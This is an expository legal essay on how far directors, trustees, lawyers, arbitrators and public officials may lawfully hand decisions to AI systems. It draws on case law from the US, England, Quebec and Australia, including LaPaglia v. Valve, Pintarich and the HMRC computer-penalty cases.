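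A voter who asks a chatbot which party is closest to their views and then marks the ballot has voted personally, even if they follow the answer without question. Someone who has an AI agent fill in their mother's postal ballot may be committing an offence under the *Representation of the People Act 1983*, which prohibits voting "as some other person". If the software is only an instrument, the person using it is the one who voted. This application of the Act is an interpretation, because Parliament wrote the offence long before AI agents existed.

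Sworn statements are personal because a witness vouches for what they saw or know and risks punishment for lying. An assistant may type the statement, but its contents must come from the witness's own memory. In England, the Civil Justice Council is now applying this idea to AI. Its *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026) opened a consultation on whether lawyers need new rules. According to Legal Futures' *CJC calls for declaration about AI use in drafting witness statements*, the council proposed that lawyers declare that they did not use AI to prepare witness statements for trial. Whittaker, in *Court documents and AI*, explains that the concern is AI generating evidence on which a court is asked to rely. The declaration is still only a proposal, and in a later update Weightmans (2026) did not expect the council's final report until later in the year.

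### Directors

A foolish will can still be valid, and a vote counts even if the voter hasn't read the manifestos. The law requires only that the choice be the person's own. It requires more of people who hold an office, because they decide for others who rely on their judgment. According to the treatise, neither company directors nor trustees may delegate powers that someone chose them personally to exercise. Directors therefore cannot attend board meetings by proxy.

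Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where section 141(a) of the General Corporation Law requires a company's business to be managed "by or under the direction of" its board. The words "under the direction of" let directors leave daily business to officers and employees. Section 141(b) requires every director to be a natural person, so a Delaware company cannot give a board seat to an AI agent.

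Delaware's courts call it abdication when directors give up the power to direct the company. In *Grimes v. Donald* (1996), a shareholder claimed that a board had abdicated by promising its chief executive a very large payment if the directors interfered unreasonably with how he ran the business. The Delaware Supreme Court disagreed because the board could still overrule him, though it might have to pay for doing so. The case suggests that a board could let a treasury program trade currencies within limits that the board had set and could change. A contract that bound the board to follow the program's recommendations for five years would be much harder to defend.

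Boards mostly take advice, and section 141(e) protects directors who rely on it in good faith. The protection covers company records and reports from officers, employees and board committees. It also covers advice from outside experts if the company chose the expert with reasonable care and the directors reasonably believe the subject is within the expert's competence. An AI system is not an officer, an employee or an "other person" (the statute's term for an outside expert), so a recommendation directly from the software seems to fall outside most of these categories. If the finance director studies the output and presents a report based on it, the board is relying on the finance director, and the protection is more likely to apply.

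Even then, the directors have to think about what they are told. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the directors of Trans Union approved the sale of the company after a two-hour meeting and a 20-minute oral presentation by the chief executive. They had not seen the merger agreement and did not ask how he had arrived at the price of $55 a share. The Delaware Supreme Court held that they had been grossly negligent and that the statute did not protect blind reliance. A board that approved a takeover because a model had scored it 92 out of 100, without asking what went into the score, would look very similar, though this again extends existing law a little by argument.

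A Delaware ruling of March 2026 involved a chatbot but did not test section 141(a). Fortune (2026) reported that the chief executive of Krafton, a games publisher, had used ChatGPT to plan the removal of the head of a studio Krafton owned, in order to avoid a $250 million bonus. Vice Chancellor Lori Will ruled against Krafton and described the chatbot's part in devising the strategy. Krafton was still responsible for the plan even though it came from ChatGPT.

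### Trustees

Older trust law strictly limited delegation, which made little sense when the trustee was a widow or family friend who knew little about investment. The Uniform Prudent Investor Act of 1994, a model statute that nearly every American state has adopted in some form, relaxed the rule. Under section 9, a trustee may delegate investment and management functions that a prudent trustee of comparable skills could properly delegate. The trustee must take reasonable care in selecting the agent, setting the scope and terms of the delegation, and periodically reviewing the agent's actions.

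Suppose an uncle is trustee of $800,000 for his niece and hires an advisory firm that uses AI to choose investments. He should look into the firm's record and fees, tell it that she needs $30,000 a year for university from next autumn, and check regularly that the firm is following those terms. An annual review might be enough with a cautious human adviser, but it may be too infrequent here because a program can rearrange a whole portfolio in an afternoon.

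If the uncle fulfills the three duties, section 9 relieves him of liability for the firm's decisions. The firm owes the trust a duty of reasonable care and submits to the local courts, so the niece can sue the firm in place of the trustee. If the uncle instead subscribes to an AI agent and runs it himself, nobody has accepted the delegation, because software cannot owe a duty of care or appear in court. Arguably, the better reading is that he has not delegated at all and is investing the money himself with a tool, which makes him responsible for every trade. The three duties are still a sensible guide to using the tool prudently, but fulfilling them would not relieve him of liability.

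Section 9 also does not address the more delicate choices that some trusts leave to a trustee, such as whether an uncle serving as trustee should give money this year to a niece with a drug problem. The person who set up the trust probably chose the uncle because he knows her.

### Lawyers

Lawyers may delegate much of their work but remain fully responsible for it. The American Bar Association's Model Rules, which states adapt, require supervising lawyers to make reasonable efforts to ensure that junior lawyers and non-lawyer helpers meet professional standards. The association applied these rules to AI in an advisory opinion, Formal Opinion 512, in July 2024. Under that opinion, how much a lawyer must check depends on the tool and the task, but a lawyer may not leave work that calls for professional judgment to the software alone.

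Courts have been less flexible about citations. Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) describes a run of American decisions from that year:

- In *Whiting v. City of Athens*, the Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit imposed punitive fines of $15,000 after finding at least two dozen invented citations. It said that no filing should contain a citation that a lawyer has not personally "read and verified".
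- In *Lexos Media v. Overstock*, a federal court in Kansas sanctioned all five lawyers on a case, with penalties that varied by role, and called the duty to check "nondelegable".
- In *Hill v. Workday*, a federal court in California sanctioned a supervising partner who had never read a brief that his associate prepared with an AI research tool.

All of these lawyers were free to use AI. They were at fault for signing or supervising papers that they hadn't checked. English courts take the same view, and the Civil Justice Council's proposals fit it. The council would not require lawyers to say whether they had used AI to prepare a document, as long as it names the lawyer who takes professional responsibility for it. There would be exceptions for documents such as witness statements.

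### Arbitrators

An arbitrator is a private judge whom the parties agree to use instead of a court. The arbitrator's powers come from that agreement, so an arbitrator who lets someone else decide gives the parties a decision-maker they did not agree to. In the United States, section 10(a)(4) of the Federal Arbitration Act lets a court set aside an award if the arbitrators "exceeded their powers".

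Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* describes *LaPaglia v. Valve* as the first court case over whether an arbitrator who drafts with AI has outsourced the role. John LaPaglia had claimed that Valve's online game store, Steam, overcharged him in breach of antitrust law. The arbitrator, Michael Saydah, heard his claim together with those of 22 other people and rejected it in January 2025. That April, in *Petition to Vacate Arbitration Award*, LaPaglia (2025) asked a federal court in California to throw out the award. He objected to the joint hearing and the exclusion of an expert report, and alleged that Saydah had handed his role to AI.

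LaPaglia's evidence on the last point was circumstantial. The hearing had lasted ten days and produced a 2,000-page transcript. Saydah issued a 29-page award 15 days after the last brief, over Christmas and New Year, just as he was due to leave for the Galápagos. During a break, he had mentioned using ChatGPT to write an article about his aviation club. The award also contained facts that, according to LaPaglia, nobody had put in evidence, including a remark about horror elements in the children's game Roblox. A law clerk asked ChatGPT whether a human or an AI had written the Roblox paragraph, and the response was that the style suggested AI.

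LaPaglia argued that the arbitration agreement called for "a neutral arbitrator", a written decision and a statement of reasons, and that the parties expected a human being to provide them. He compared ChatGPT to an unqualified impostor whose presence on an arbitration panel had led the Ninth Circuit to set aside an award in an earlier case. The comparison is imperfect because the impostor had sat on the panel, whereas Saydah, if he used ChatGPT at all, might have used it only to tidy his prose.

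Valve replied that the only real evidence was ChatGPT's opinion of one paragraph. It added that another arbitrator had recently sanctioned LaPaglia's arbitration lawyer for citations that AI had made up, and that one of the old cases quoted in the petition did not contain the quoted words. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Iffy Claim That Arbitrator "Outsourc[ed] His Adjudicative Role to Artificial Intelligence" Dismissed* (2025) traced the quotation to an annotation printed with the case.

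The court did not reach any of this, so its decision settles nothing about AI. In *Lapaglia v. Valve Corporation* (2025), Judge Ruth Bermudez Montenegro of the US District Court for the Southern District of California dismissed the petition on December 9, 2025 for lack of jurisdiction. The Federal Arbitration Act does not by itself give federal courts jurisdiction. LaPaglia's petition raised no question of federal law, and federal courts can hear a dispute between citizens of different states only if it involves more than $75,000. His award was for zero dollars, and his claimed losses came to only $9,800.16 even when tripled. According to Valve, a state court in Washington had already confirmed the award in June. As of June 2026, Law360's running list of coverage, *Lapaglia v. Valve Corporation* (2025), had nothing later than the dismissal.

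Four months later, the Quebec Superior Court did decide the point in *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026). A care provider had claimed about C$1.2 million from a public health body, and the arbitrator, Michel Jeanniot, dismissed the claim because the provider gave notice too late. None of the articles and precedents he relied on for his own reasoning existed. Justice Martin Sheehan set the award aside and told the parties to choose a new arbitrator.

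Quebec's code does not list the use of AI as a ground for setting aside an arbitration award, so Sheehan relied on the ground that the arbitrator had not followed the agreed procedure. The parties had picked Jeanniot from a list of ten and could expect him to make the decision. Arbitrators must also keep their deliberations secret, to ensure that an award reflects only their own opinion. Sheehan emphasized the writing of reasons, because people often discover that a first impression is wrong only when they try to justify it on paper. An arbitrator may still use research assistants, clerks and translators, but must remain responsible for the drafting.

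This is stricter than the rule for lawyers, who may file a brief that software drafted after checking it. If writing the reasons is part of how an arbitrator reaches a decision, an arbitrator who only reads over a machine's reasons has skipped part of that process. But Sheehan said that minimal use of AI, or use on a less significant issue, might lead to a different result, and that a court should weigh how serious the breach was and how much it affected the award.

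Jeanniot gave a different account to the trade publication Global Arbitration Review, quoted by Mayer Brown. He said that he wrote the award himself and only afterwards asked a legal AI tool to add supporting authorities, which he did not check. If so, the software added authorities to a decision he had already made, and "delegation" is an odd name for what went wrong. Sheehan's ruling partly answers this objection, because a party could reasonably think that an arbitrator who had looked up the real cases might have changed his mind. The failure to check was serious whoever reached the conclusion, but it is stronger evidence of carelessness than of a machine having made the decision.

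The limit comes largely from the parties' agreement, so the parties can sometimes change it. Mayer Brown notes that the American Arbitration Association already offers an AI arbitrator, with the parties' consent and mandatory human review. French law is stricter and allows only a natural person to serve as an arbitrator.

### Telling advice from abdication

Directors, trustees, lawyers and arbitrators may all use AI to inform their judgment, but not to replace it. Other people can't easily tell which has happened. The account shows the same trade whether a trustee spent an afternoon studying a program's recommendation or just clicked "accept". Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions*, on the Quebec ruling, asks how anyone could detect too much reliance on AI without a glaring sign such as an invented case.

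Courts are used to inferring what someone did in private from indirect evidence. Sheehan applied the ordinary civil standard, under which a fact need only be more likely than not, and did not require expert testimony that Jeanniot had used AI. But he had unusually good evidence. As tools get better at checking their own citations, more disputes will look like LaPaglia's, where the evidence is a few strange sentences and a tight schedule. Asking a chatbot who wrote a paragraph will not help much, because its answer is a guess based on style.

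Courts can also examine conduct that leaves evidence. It is easier to establish whether a lawyer opened and read a case than whether the lawyer exercised judgment about it. Trustees who select, instruct and review an agent produce letters and statements. The Trans Union directors lost partly because they had read so little and met so briefly. Mayer Brown advises arbitrators to keep a record of how they use AI. A dated draft from before Jeanniot used the software would have strongly supported his account.

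Questioning can also help show whether a person made the decision themselves. A director who followed the software without weighing a takeover will probably struggle to explain under oath why the price seemed fair. Questioning works less well for arbitrators, because the secrecy of their deliberations limits what anyone may ask them.

None of this is entirely new, since outsiders have never known how much of a decision came from a clerk or a consultant. But a clerk can testify about who wrote what, and usually works slowly enough for the person in charge to keep up. These methods are also better at catching people who did not read the material than people who read it and always agreed. A director who reads every page of the software's reports, asks a question or two and then votes for whatever it recommends will have records that show a careful review.

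## Public powers given to a named official

The parties to an arbitration can agree to let software help with the award, because the arbitrator's power comes from them. A public official's power usually comes from a statute, and neither the official nor the people affected can change who holds it. In the Ceylon case about the widow's application, the court presumed that she could act through an agent unless the statute indicated otherwise. When Parliament gives a power of decision to a particular person or body, English courts presume that the power cannot be delegated unless the statute indicates otherwise.

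In *Barnard v National Dock Labour Board* (1953), a local board had the power to discipline dockworkers, and the Court of Appeal held that suspensions imposed by the port manager had no effect. In *Ellis v Dubowski* (1921), a council had licensed a cinema on condition that it showed only films certified by the British Board of Film Censors, a private body. The court held the condition invalid because it gave the council's decision to people with no statutory authority. The same objection could be made if a council let a software company's model decide who may drive a taxi, but this is an inference from *Ellis*, and no English court has held it.

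*AI and Public Law* (Lord Sales, 2025) gives two reasons for the rule. If someone else decides, the person Parliament chose has not made the decision, and may also escape responsibility for the result. Merely signing is not enough, and Sales cites a 1992 case in which the Home Secretary had acted as a "rubber stamp" on other people's advice. Sales is a UK Supreme Court justice, but he was giving a lecture to government lawyers in November 2025, so it does not bind any court.

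### Officials who act as the minister

Statutes give ministers far more decisions than they could make in person, so applying the rule literally would bring government to a halt. The Court of Appeal addressed this problem in *Carltona v Commissioners of Works* (1943). During the war, the government had requisitioned a food company's factory under a power that in practice belonged to a minister. A civil servant made the decision and signed the letter, and the company objected that the minister had never considered the matter. The court held that the civil servant's decision was, in law, the minister's own. The minister would have to answer to Parliament for it, and also if he gave an important matter to someone too junior to handle it.

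Strictly speaking, a minister who relies on *Carltona* has not delegated anything. The 1943 court was letting one accountable person stand in for another. A department might argue that the same principle covers software, because the department's workload is even larger than in 1943 and the minister can answer to Parliament for a bad choice of software just as for a bad choice of official. But a select committee cannot call software to explain why it refused a particular application, and the minister may not be able to explain the refusal either.

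Sales says that nobody can assume *Carltona* extends to an automated system. It also can't be assumed that a statute letting an official delegate to another person allows "delegation" to a machine, since the legislators who passed it had often not thought about automation. A public body should therefore first ask whether it has the legal power to automate its decisions.

The urgency of that question depends on what the human does. Suppose a council officer must decide whether an applicant for a taxi licence is a "fit and proper person". If an AI agent summarises the file and the officer then decides, Sales thinks whether the council has the power to use the agent this way may not be a significant issue. If the agent grants and refuses licences while the officer only watches the monthly totals, the nature of the decision-making has arguably changed, and the council needs to find a power that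 covers it.

English courts have had few chances to settle this. The Nuffield Foundation's *Public law litigation in the automated state* describes a lack of judicial scrutiny and reports that the Public Law Project, a legal charity, had 55 algorithmic tools in government decision-making on its register in 2025.

### Penalties issued by a computer

The closest cases come from tax tribunals and concern computers that follow fixed rules. Section 100 of the Taxes Management Act 1970 lets an authorised officer impose a penalty of whatever amount "in his opinion, is correct or appropriate". In *Khan Properties v HMRC* (2017), a company challenged a penalty that HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, had issued for a late return. According to Ross Martin's *Computer not permitted to issue penalties*, the tribunal held that the section requires a "flesh and blood" human being. Mazars'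 *Company tax return late filing penalty must be issued by an individual* adds that the tribunal found no tax equivalent of section 2 of the Social Security Act 1998, which lets a computer issue certain decisions if an authorised officer is responsible for operating it. The tribunal cancelled the penalty.

HMRC could not easily fix this problem with better paperwork. In a 2018 case described in RPC's *Expion*, HMRC told the taxpayer that it could not name the person who had decided on the penalties because its computer systems had issued them automatically. The tribunal held those penalties invalid too.

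Parliament then changed the law. Under section 103 of the *Finance Act 2020*, HMRC itself may do anything that tax legislation allows one of its officers to do, "whether by means involving the use of a computer or otherwise". The section applies as if it had always been in force, except for taxpayers who had won on the point before 11 March 2020.

The Court of Appeal considered section 103 in *Peter Marano v The Commissioners for HMRC* (2024). Marano had not filed his tax return for 2012–13, and the resulting penalties included one of £574,422. He owed a return only if an officer had given him notice to file one. HMRC had records showing that a notice had gone out, but no evidence of how any officer had been involved. The Upper Tribunal thought this evidence was insufficient and would have allowed his appeal without section 103. The Court of Appeal agreed with the tribunal that, under the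 section, HMRC no longer had to prove an officer's involvement.

The ruling gives only limited help to a department that wants to use AI. The judges expressly left open whether section 103 allows a process with no human involvement, and Lady Justice Asplin wrote that the section "is not intended to authorise the use of artificial intelligence". Travers Smith's *Section 103* (2020) had read it as authorising that use. Both sides in *Marano* accepted that HMRC had no computers that made decisions themselves, so Asplin's remark was not needed for the result, and a later court could depart from it. Even so, a department would take a risk by relying on general words about computers to let an AI agent set penalties.

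### Whether there was a decision at all

Automation raises a further problem if a power can be used only by making a "decision". In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), judges of the Federal Court of Australia disagreed about what that word means.

Joseph Pintarich owed A$1,156,787.72, including about $335,000 in interest for late payment. His accountant asked the tax office to waive the interest. Ian Celantano, the official handling the request, entered some details into a template letter system, and the letter it produced was sent without him reading it. The letter stated that the tax office agreed to accept $839,115.43 by 30 January 2015, which it described as including interest. Pintarich showed the letter to his bank, borrowed the money and paid on time. In 2016 the tax office waived only a small part of the interest. Pintarich argued that it had already used its power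 to waive nearly all of it and could not use the power again.

All three judges thought Pintarich's reading of the letter was the natural one, but two still ruled against him. They held that a decision to waive the interest required both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward act expressing it. Celantano had not reached any conclusion about the interest, so nobody had made the decision announced in the letter. He had wrongly believed that he lacked the authority to waive so much.

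Justice Kerr dissented. He thought it would undermine administrative law if an agency could disown an apparent decision by pointing to what its official was thinking. A court order is still a decision even if it does not express what the judge intended. Kerr would have asked whether the official's conduct was within the agency's normal practices and whether the world at large would understand the result as a decision. He also observed that computers were already making decisions without human thought, and that the legal idea of a decision "cannot be static".

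The majority's test produces odd results if an agency automates a whole process. Suppose a program approves 10,000 grant applications overnight and nobody looks at them. Under a strict reading of the test, nobody has decided anything, so the agency could withdraw the approvals because it chose to leave people out. The majority may not have meant to go that far. They called the facts "quite unusual", said such a mismatch was unlikely to arise very often, and accepted that their description of a decision might not suit every legal issue. Kerr doubted that the problem would stay rare, and AI agents that write and send their own letters make his doubt more convincing.

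But Kerr's approach would not simply let software exercise public powers. He relied on the facts that Celantano had been given the case and had authority to waive the interest. If an AI agent had sent the letter with no authorised official involved, Pintarich would have had a harder case to make, even to Kerr. In England, Sales treats it as an open question whether an automated system's output is a "decision" in the sense a particular statute requires.

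### Statutes that name a decision-maker for the computer

Australian legislators have often settled the question by authorising automated decisions in the statute itself. Since 2001, section 6A of the Social Security (Administration) Act has let the head of the department arrange for computer programs to make decisions. The Attorney-General's Department's *Use of automated decision-making by government* (2024) counted 46 instances of primary legislation authorising automated decisions, in fields including migration, biosecurity and aged care.

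The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (March 2026), written for agencies that want legislation drafted, says that a system needs express legislative authority to make an administrative decision under a statute. It adds that the legislation should name, by title, the person with ultimate responsibility, such as the minister or the head of the department. The legislation typically provides that the system's decision "is taken to be made" by that person. The note states that it is not official policy, but it shows how drafters now approach the problem.

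If a clause of this kind had covered the letter, it would have made a difference to someone in Pintarich's position, because the law would have treated the output as the official's decision whatever the official was thinking. Such a clause also gives a court someone to hold responsible. But it is a legal fiction, and the official whose name is on 50,000 decisions may not have considered any of them. The British Social Security Act of 1998 differs slightly by letting the computer itself make the decision. Counsel's *Good decision making AI ADM in welfare benefits* points out that the Act presumes human responsibility and was passed long before large language models.

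Parliament can authorise a program to calculate debts, but the program must calculate them as the legislation requires. Section 6A had been in force for years when Australia ran Robodebt, an automated debt-recovery scheme that wrongly assessed at least 450,000 people as owing the government money. A royal commission found in 2023 that the scheme was unlawful.

It is also unclear which programs the older clauses cover. The Attorney-General's Department says that most federal automation applies fairly simple rules, such as approving a payment if an identity document shows that the applicant is over 18. The department contrasts this with a system that learns from past cases what counts as a "charitable purpose" and then judges new applications. The words "computer program" are wide enough to cover both. An Australian court would not have to follow Asplin's remark about section 103, but it might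 similarly ask what kind of computing the legislature had in mind.

### Leaving room for the unusual case

A public body that has power to use software may still act unlawfully if it uses the software in a way that fetters its statutory discretion. A body fetters its discretion when it binds itself in advance and so no longer considers individual cases on their merits. It may still adopt a policy. In *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology* (1971), the ministry had a rule against paying grants for items that cost less than £25 each, and it refused a grant to a company that had bought a great many gas cylinders. The House of Lords held that the rule was lawful as long as the ministry was willing to listen to anyone with something new to say.

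Software can fail that test because nobody built a way for it to consider what an applicant says. A program that rejects every applicant for a taxi licence who has a conviction will reject someone convicted of stealing a bicycle 30 years ago. Sales suggests that courts may find automated systems inappropriate where a power calls for case-by-case treatment or where exceptions to a policy are likely. He adds that AI, at least at present, is not well suited to judgments such as whether someone is "of good character". The Office of Parliamentary Counsel gives a similar list, including whether a person is fit and proper and whether an action is in the public interest. It tells agencies to take advice from the Attorney-General's Department before asking for legislation that would automate such judgments, and warns that parliamentary committees will look for inflexible criteria.

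Sales describes programs that apply rigid criteria and a single statistical model to everyone, a description that best fits older software. An AI agent built on a language model can read the bicycle thief's letter and take it into account, so it need not be inflexible. But this strengthens the other objection, because the more an agent weighs the merits of each case, the more clearly it exercises a discretion that Parliament gave to the named official.

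Sales also acknowledges the case for consistency. Courts increasingly accept that applying a policy consistently makes government fairer and more predictable, and people sometimes have a right to have their applications decided under the state's adopted policy. Officers who disagree about old convictions may treat applicants less fairly than a program that applies the council's policy and passes unusual cases to a person.

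Sales thinks the rule against fettering may mean that officials exercising discretionary powers can use AI only as an aid, for instance to raise "red flags" on cases that need a closer look. The law already lets officials take advice as long as the adviser doesn't dictate the decision. In *Lavender v Minister of Housing* (1970), the housing minister refused permission to extract gravel from farmland because his policy was to follow the agriculture minister's objections. The court quashed the refusal because the agriculture minister had in effect made the decision.

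According to Sales, the use of an automated system could be lawful if the human decision-maker can show three things:

- They exercised meaningful oversight of the decision, and not just as a token gesture.
- They had the authority and the competence to change it.
- They considered all of the relevant data.

The taxi officer could fail any of these without breaking an explicit instruction. An officer who clears 300 recommendations in a day has probably not overseen them meaningfully. If officers must write to a manager each time they disagree with the agent, they have the authority to change a result but a good reason not to use it. An officer who sees only the agent's four-line summary has not considered the relevant data, because the summary may omit the letter about the bicycle.

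The third condition is the most demanding. If the officer must go through everything that matters in each file, the council loses much of the time it hoped to save. It could have the officer read only the flagged files, as in Sales's example, but somebody still has to decide the others. If the agent grants those licences automatically, nobody has overseen them. That may be tolerable if the statute entitles anyone who meets fixed criteria to a licence, but it is harder to defend if the statute requires the council to be satisfied that each driver is fit.

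Sales also wants courts to look at how well the official understood the software. The official should have considered whether its inputs have a justifiable link to the purpose of the decision, how accurate it is in live use, how much weight to give to factors it leaves out, and how uncertain the connection is between its inputs and its prediction. A council officer could not work all of this out alone, so in practice the council would have to test the system and give its officers the results. Data-protection law has separate rules about human involvement in automated decisions, and a body that complies with them may still have fettered its discretion or lacked the power to automate.

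### Where reform stands

The Robodebt royal commission recommended that Australia consider a consistent legal framework for automation in government services, and a body to monitor and audit the systems. Australia does not have that framework yet. The Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025) records a public consultation that ended in January 2025. Pollock's *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the government listed the framework among its AI safety priorities.

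Kate Chaney, an independent MP, lost patience and introduced her own bill on 7 September. According to The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt*, the bill would carry out both recommendations and apply across federal departments and agencies. Kate Chaney's *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care* (2026) says the government was unlikely to support the bill because it was developing its own safeguards, on which the department was still consulting. Until a new framework arrives, the existing provisions, which differ in their wording and safeguards, continue to apply.

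New Zealand has started later. Its justice minister asked for a review of the law on automated government decisions, and the New Zealand Law Commission's *Law Commission to review automated decision-making by government* (2026) announced the review in April.

The Law Commission, the official body that recommends changes to the law in England and Wales, added a project on automated decisions in the public sector in its *14th programme of Law Reform* (2025). It says that basic questions are still unanswered, such as whether a public body may lawfully use an automated system to carry out a particular statutory function. It plans to begin with a scoping phase to identify significant systems across government and the legal barriers they face, and then to look for general solutions and work with individual departments. It does not appear to have published any results from the scoping phase yet.

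The project could lead to an overall legal framework, separate reforms for particular departments, or a best-practice guide. A guide might help officials supervise software properly, but it could not give a council a power that Parliament had withheld.

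## Guidance and supervision in United States law

Parliament can let a computer make almost any public decision if it says so clearly enough. Congress has less freedom because the Constitution limits what power it can delegate and to whom. Congress must guide an agency on how to use delegated power, and the agency must supervise any private body that helps it. No American court appears to have applied either requirement to an AI agent, so how they would apply to software remains unsettled.

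### The intelligible principle

The guidance requirement goes back to *J.W. Hampton v. United States* (1928), a Supreme Court case about the import duty on barium dioxide. Congress had set the duty at four cents a pound but allowed the president to change it, within limits, if it did not cover the difference between American and foreign production costs. President Coolidge raised it to six cents, and an importer objected that only Congress could set taxes. The Court upheld the higher duty because Congress had given the president an "intelligible principle" to follow.

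The Congressional Research Service's *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (2026) explains that courts now ask whether Congress has made clear the general policy an agency must pursue and the boundaries of its authority. This test is easy to meet, and the Supreme Court has accepted an instruction to set "fair and equitable" prices. The Harvard Law Review's *FCC v. Consumers' Research* notes that the Court has struck down legislation on this ground only twice, both times in 1935. The rulings concerned the National Industrial Recovery Act of 1933. One provision let the president ban interstate shipments of oil produced above state quotas, but didn't say when he should. Another let him approve codes of "fair competition" for whole industries, mostly drafted by trade associations, and gave him almost no guidance on what made competition fair.

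Opponents of broad delegation have hoped since 2019, when four justices showed interest, that the Supreme Court would revive the nondelegation doctrine. The Court disappointed them in *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research* (2025). Telecom carriers must pay into a fund that subsidises services for groups such as poor and rural customers, and Congress left the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to work out how much. According to Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rejects Nondelegation Challenge To The FCC's Universal Service Fund* (2025), the Court ruled 6–3 that Congress had not given away its power. The statute refers to "sufficient" support, which the majority read as setting both a minimum and a maximum.

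In June 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear a case about refrigerant gases that would have let it modify or replace the 1928 test, as Law360 reports in *Supreme Court Won't Review HFC Reduction Law*. The refusal sets no precedent and leaves the test in force.

### Whether an objective can guide a machine

Cary Coglianese and David Lehr argued in *Regulating by Robot* (2017) that federal agencies could use machine learning without violating this doctrine. A machine-learning program needs a mathematical objective to maximise or minimise. For example, a transport agency that wants to predict which trucks will fail a brake inspection trains the program on past inspections to make as few wrong predictions as possible. If a phrase as loose as "fair and equitable" can guide an agency, this far more exact objective should be able to guide a program, which cannot replace it with one of its own.

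The argument works well for brake inspections, but Congress has to supply the principle, and the agency writes the formula. In *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001), the Supreme Court said that an agency cannot fix a statute that lacks a principle by adopting a narrow one itself. A precise formula therefore helps only if Congress has already given adequate guidance and somebody objects that the agency has passed its discretion on to a machine.

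The argument fits AI agents built on language models less well. Suppose Congress tells the agency to fine trucking companies that operate "unsafely", and an official asks an AI agent to find the unsafe ones in the inspection records. The developer trained the underlying model on mathematical objectives, such as predicting the next word and giving answers that scored well, but none of these defines an unsafe trucking company. The agent has only the official's sentence to go on, so it must decide for itself whether three worn tyres are worse than a falsified logbook.

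That sentence may still give enough guidance, because the test is lax. If "fair and equitable" can guide an agency, "unsafe" can probably guide software. But the agency can no longer rely on Coglianese and Lehr's more attractive argument that a formula constrains a machine more tightly than a statute constrains an official.

The constitutional test also does not account for the agency's role in interpreting the statute. When Congress writes "unsafely", it expects the agency to work out what the word means, often by publishing rules that people can comment on and challenge. An official who copies the word into a prompt leaves all of that interpretation to the AI agent.

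### Private bodies under public supervision

Agencies usually buy their AI from companies, which makes the private nondelegation doctrine relevant. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), Congress had let the largest coal producers and the miners negotiate wages and hours that would bind the other producers in their district. The Supreme Court called this "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form" because it let businesses regulate their competitors.

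Congress then amended the act to let boards of coal producers propose minimum prices, which a federal commission could approve, reject or change. The Court upheld this arrangement in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins* (1940) because the boards worked under the commission's "authority and surveillance".

*Consumers' Research* took the same approach to the telecom fund. A private non-profit company runs the fund, estimates its expenses and submits projections of the carriers' revenues. The FCC uses these figures to calculate what the carriers owe. The challengers complained that the FCC rubber-stamped them. The Court answered that it was enough that the company's recommendations could not take effect until the agency approved them, "regardless of how freely given" that approval was. Under the FCC's rules, the figures even count as approved if the commission does nothing for 14 days.

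The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, had ruled the other way. According to Notice & Comment, the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog, the court objected to a "double-layered delegation", from Congress to the FCC and from the FCC to the company. An agency that hires a vendor's AI agent arguably creates the same two layers. The Supreme Court considered each layer separately and rejected the idea that two objections that failed individually could succeed together.

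### Approving every recommendation

If the AI agent recommends 400 fines in a month and the official approves them all unchanged, that seems to satisfy the private nondelegation doctrine under the Court's wording. No fine takes effect without the official's approval, and the doctrine does not depend on how much thought the official gave it.

A trucking company could argue that what the Court said about "such schemes" in the telecom case doesn't apply to one that gives the agency less control. The FCC appoints the private company's board, approves its budget and can revise its projections. An agency that subscribes to a commercial model has no say in who runs the developer, and may be unable to find out how the model weighs an inspection record. Still, the agency can reject any fine, and the Court mostly emphasized that kind of power.

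The official is more vulnerable under the statute. The FCC had let state utility commissions decide where established phone companies must lease parts of their networks to rivals. In *U.S. Telecom Association v. FCC* (2004), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. ruled this unlawful. It held that an agency may normally pass decisions to its own staff unless Congress has indicated otherwise, but may pass them to outsiders only if Congress has affirmatively authorised it. The court reasoned that delegating to outsiders blurs accountability and that outsiders may not share the agency's goals. An agency may still ask them for facts and advice, but the judges warned that it may not "rubber-stamp" their decisions and call them advice.

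The two rulings on rubber stamps are compatible because they address different questions. *Consumers' Research* concerns what the Constitution allows Congress to arrange, and *U.S. Telecom* rests on a presumption about what Congress meant, which Congress can override with a clear enough statute. The official with the 400 fines could therefore win on the constitutional question and still lose because Congress gave the decision to the agency and nobody there made it.

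If a statute promises a hearing, the official who decides must also consider the evidence. *Morgan v. United States* (1936) concerned the secretary of agriculture's power to set the rates that traders charged at the Kansas City stockyards. The Supreme Court held that "the one who decides must hear", though subordinates could sift and summarise the evidence first. But when the dispute returned in 1941, the Court said that nobody should have questioned the secretary about how he reached his decision.

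A trucking company might therefore be entitled to have an official consider its case but have little chance of finding out whether one did. Time stamps showing 400 approvals in 20 minutes would help, as would saved prompts like those in the dispute over humanities grants that officials cancelled using ChatGPT.

### Acting first, with review afterwards

An agency might let an AI agent issue fines and have an official review only those that companies appeal. Two federal appeals courts have disagreed about a similar arrangement in horse racing.

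In 2020 Congress authorized a private corporation, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, to propose national rules on doping and racetrack safety and gave it a large role in enforcing them, overseen by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The Volokh Conspiracy's *My Amicus Cert Petition in the Horseracing Case* recounts that the Fifth Circuit found the law unconstitutional in 2022 and that Congress amended it within about six weeks. The amendment gave the FTC more control over the rules, and the Fifth Circuit and another court now accept the Authority's role in making them. The two courts still disagree about enforcement, even after the Supreme Court told them to reconsider in light of *Consumers' Research*.

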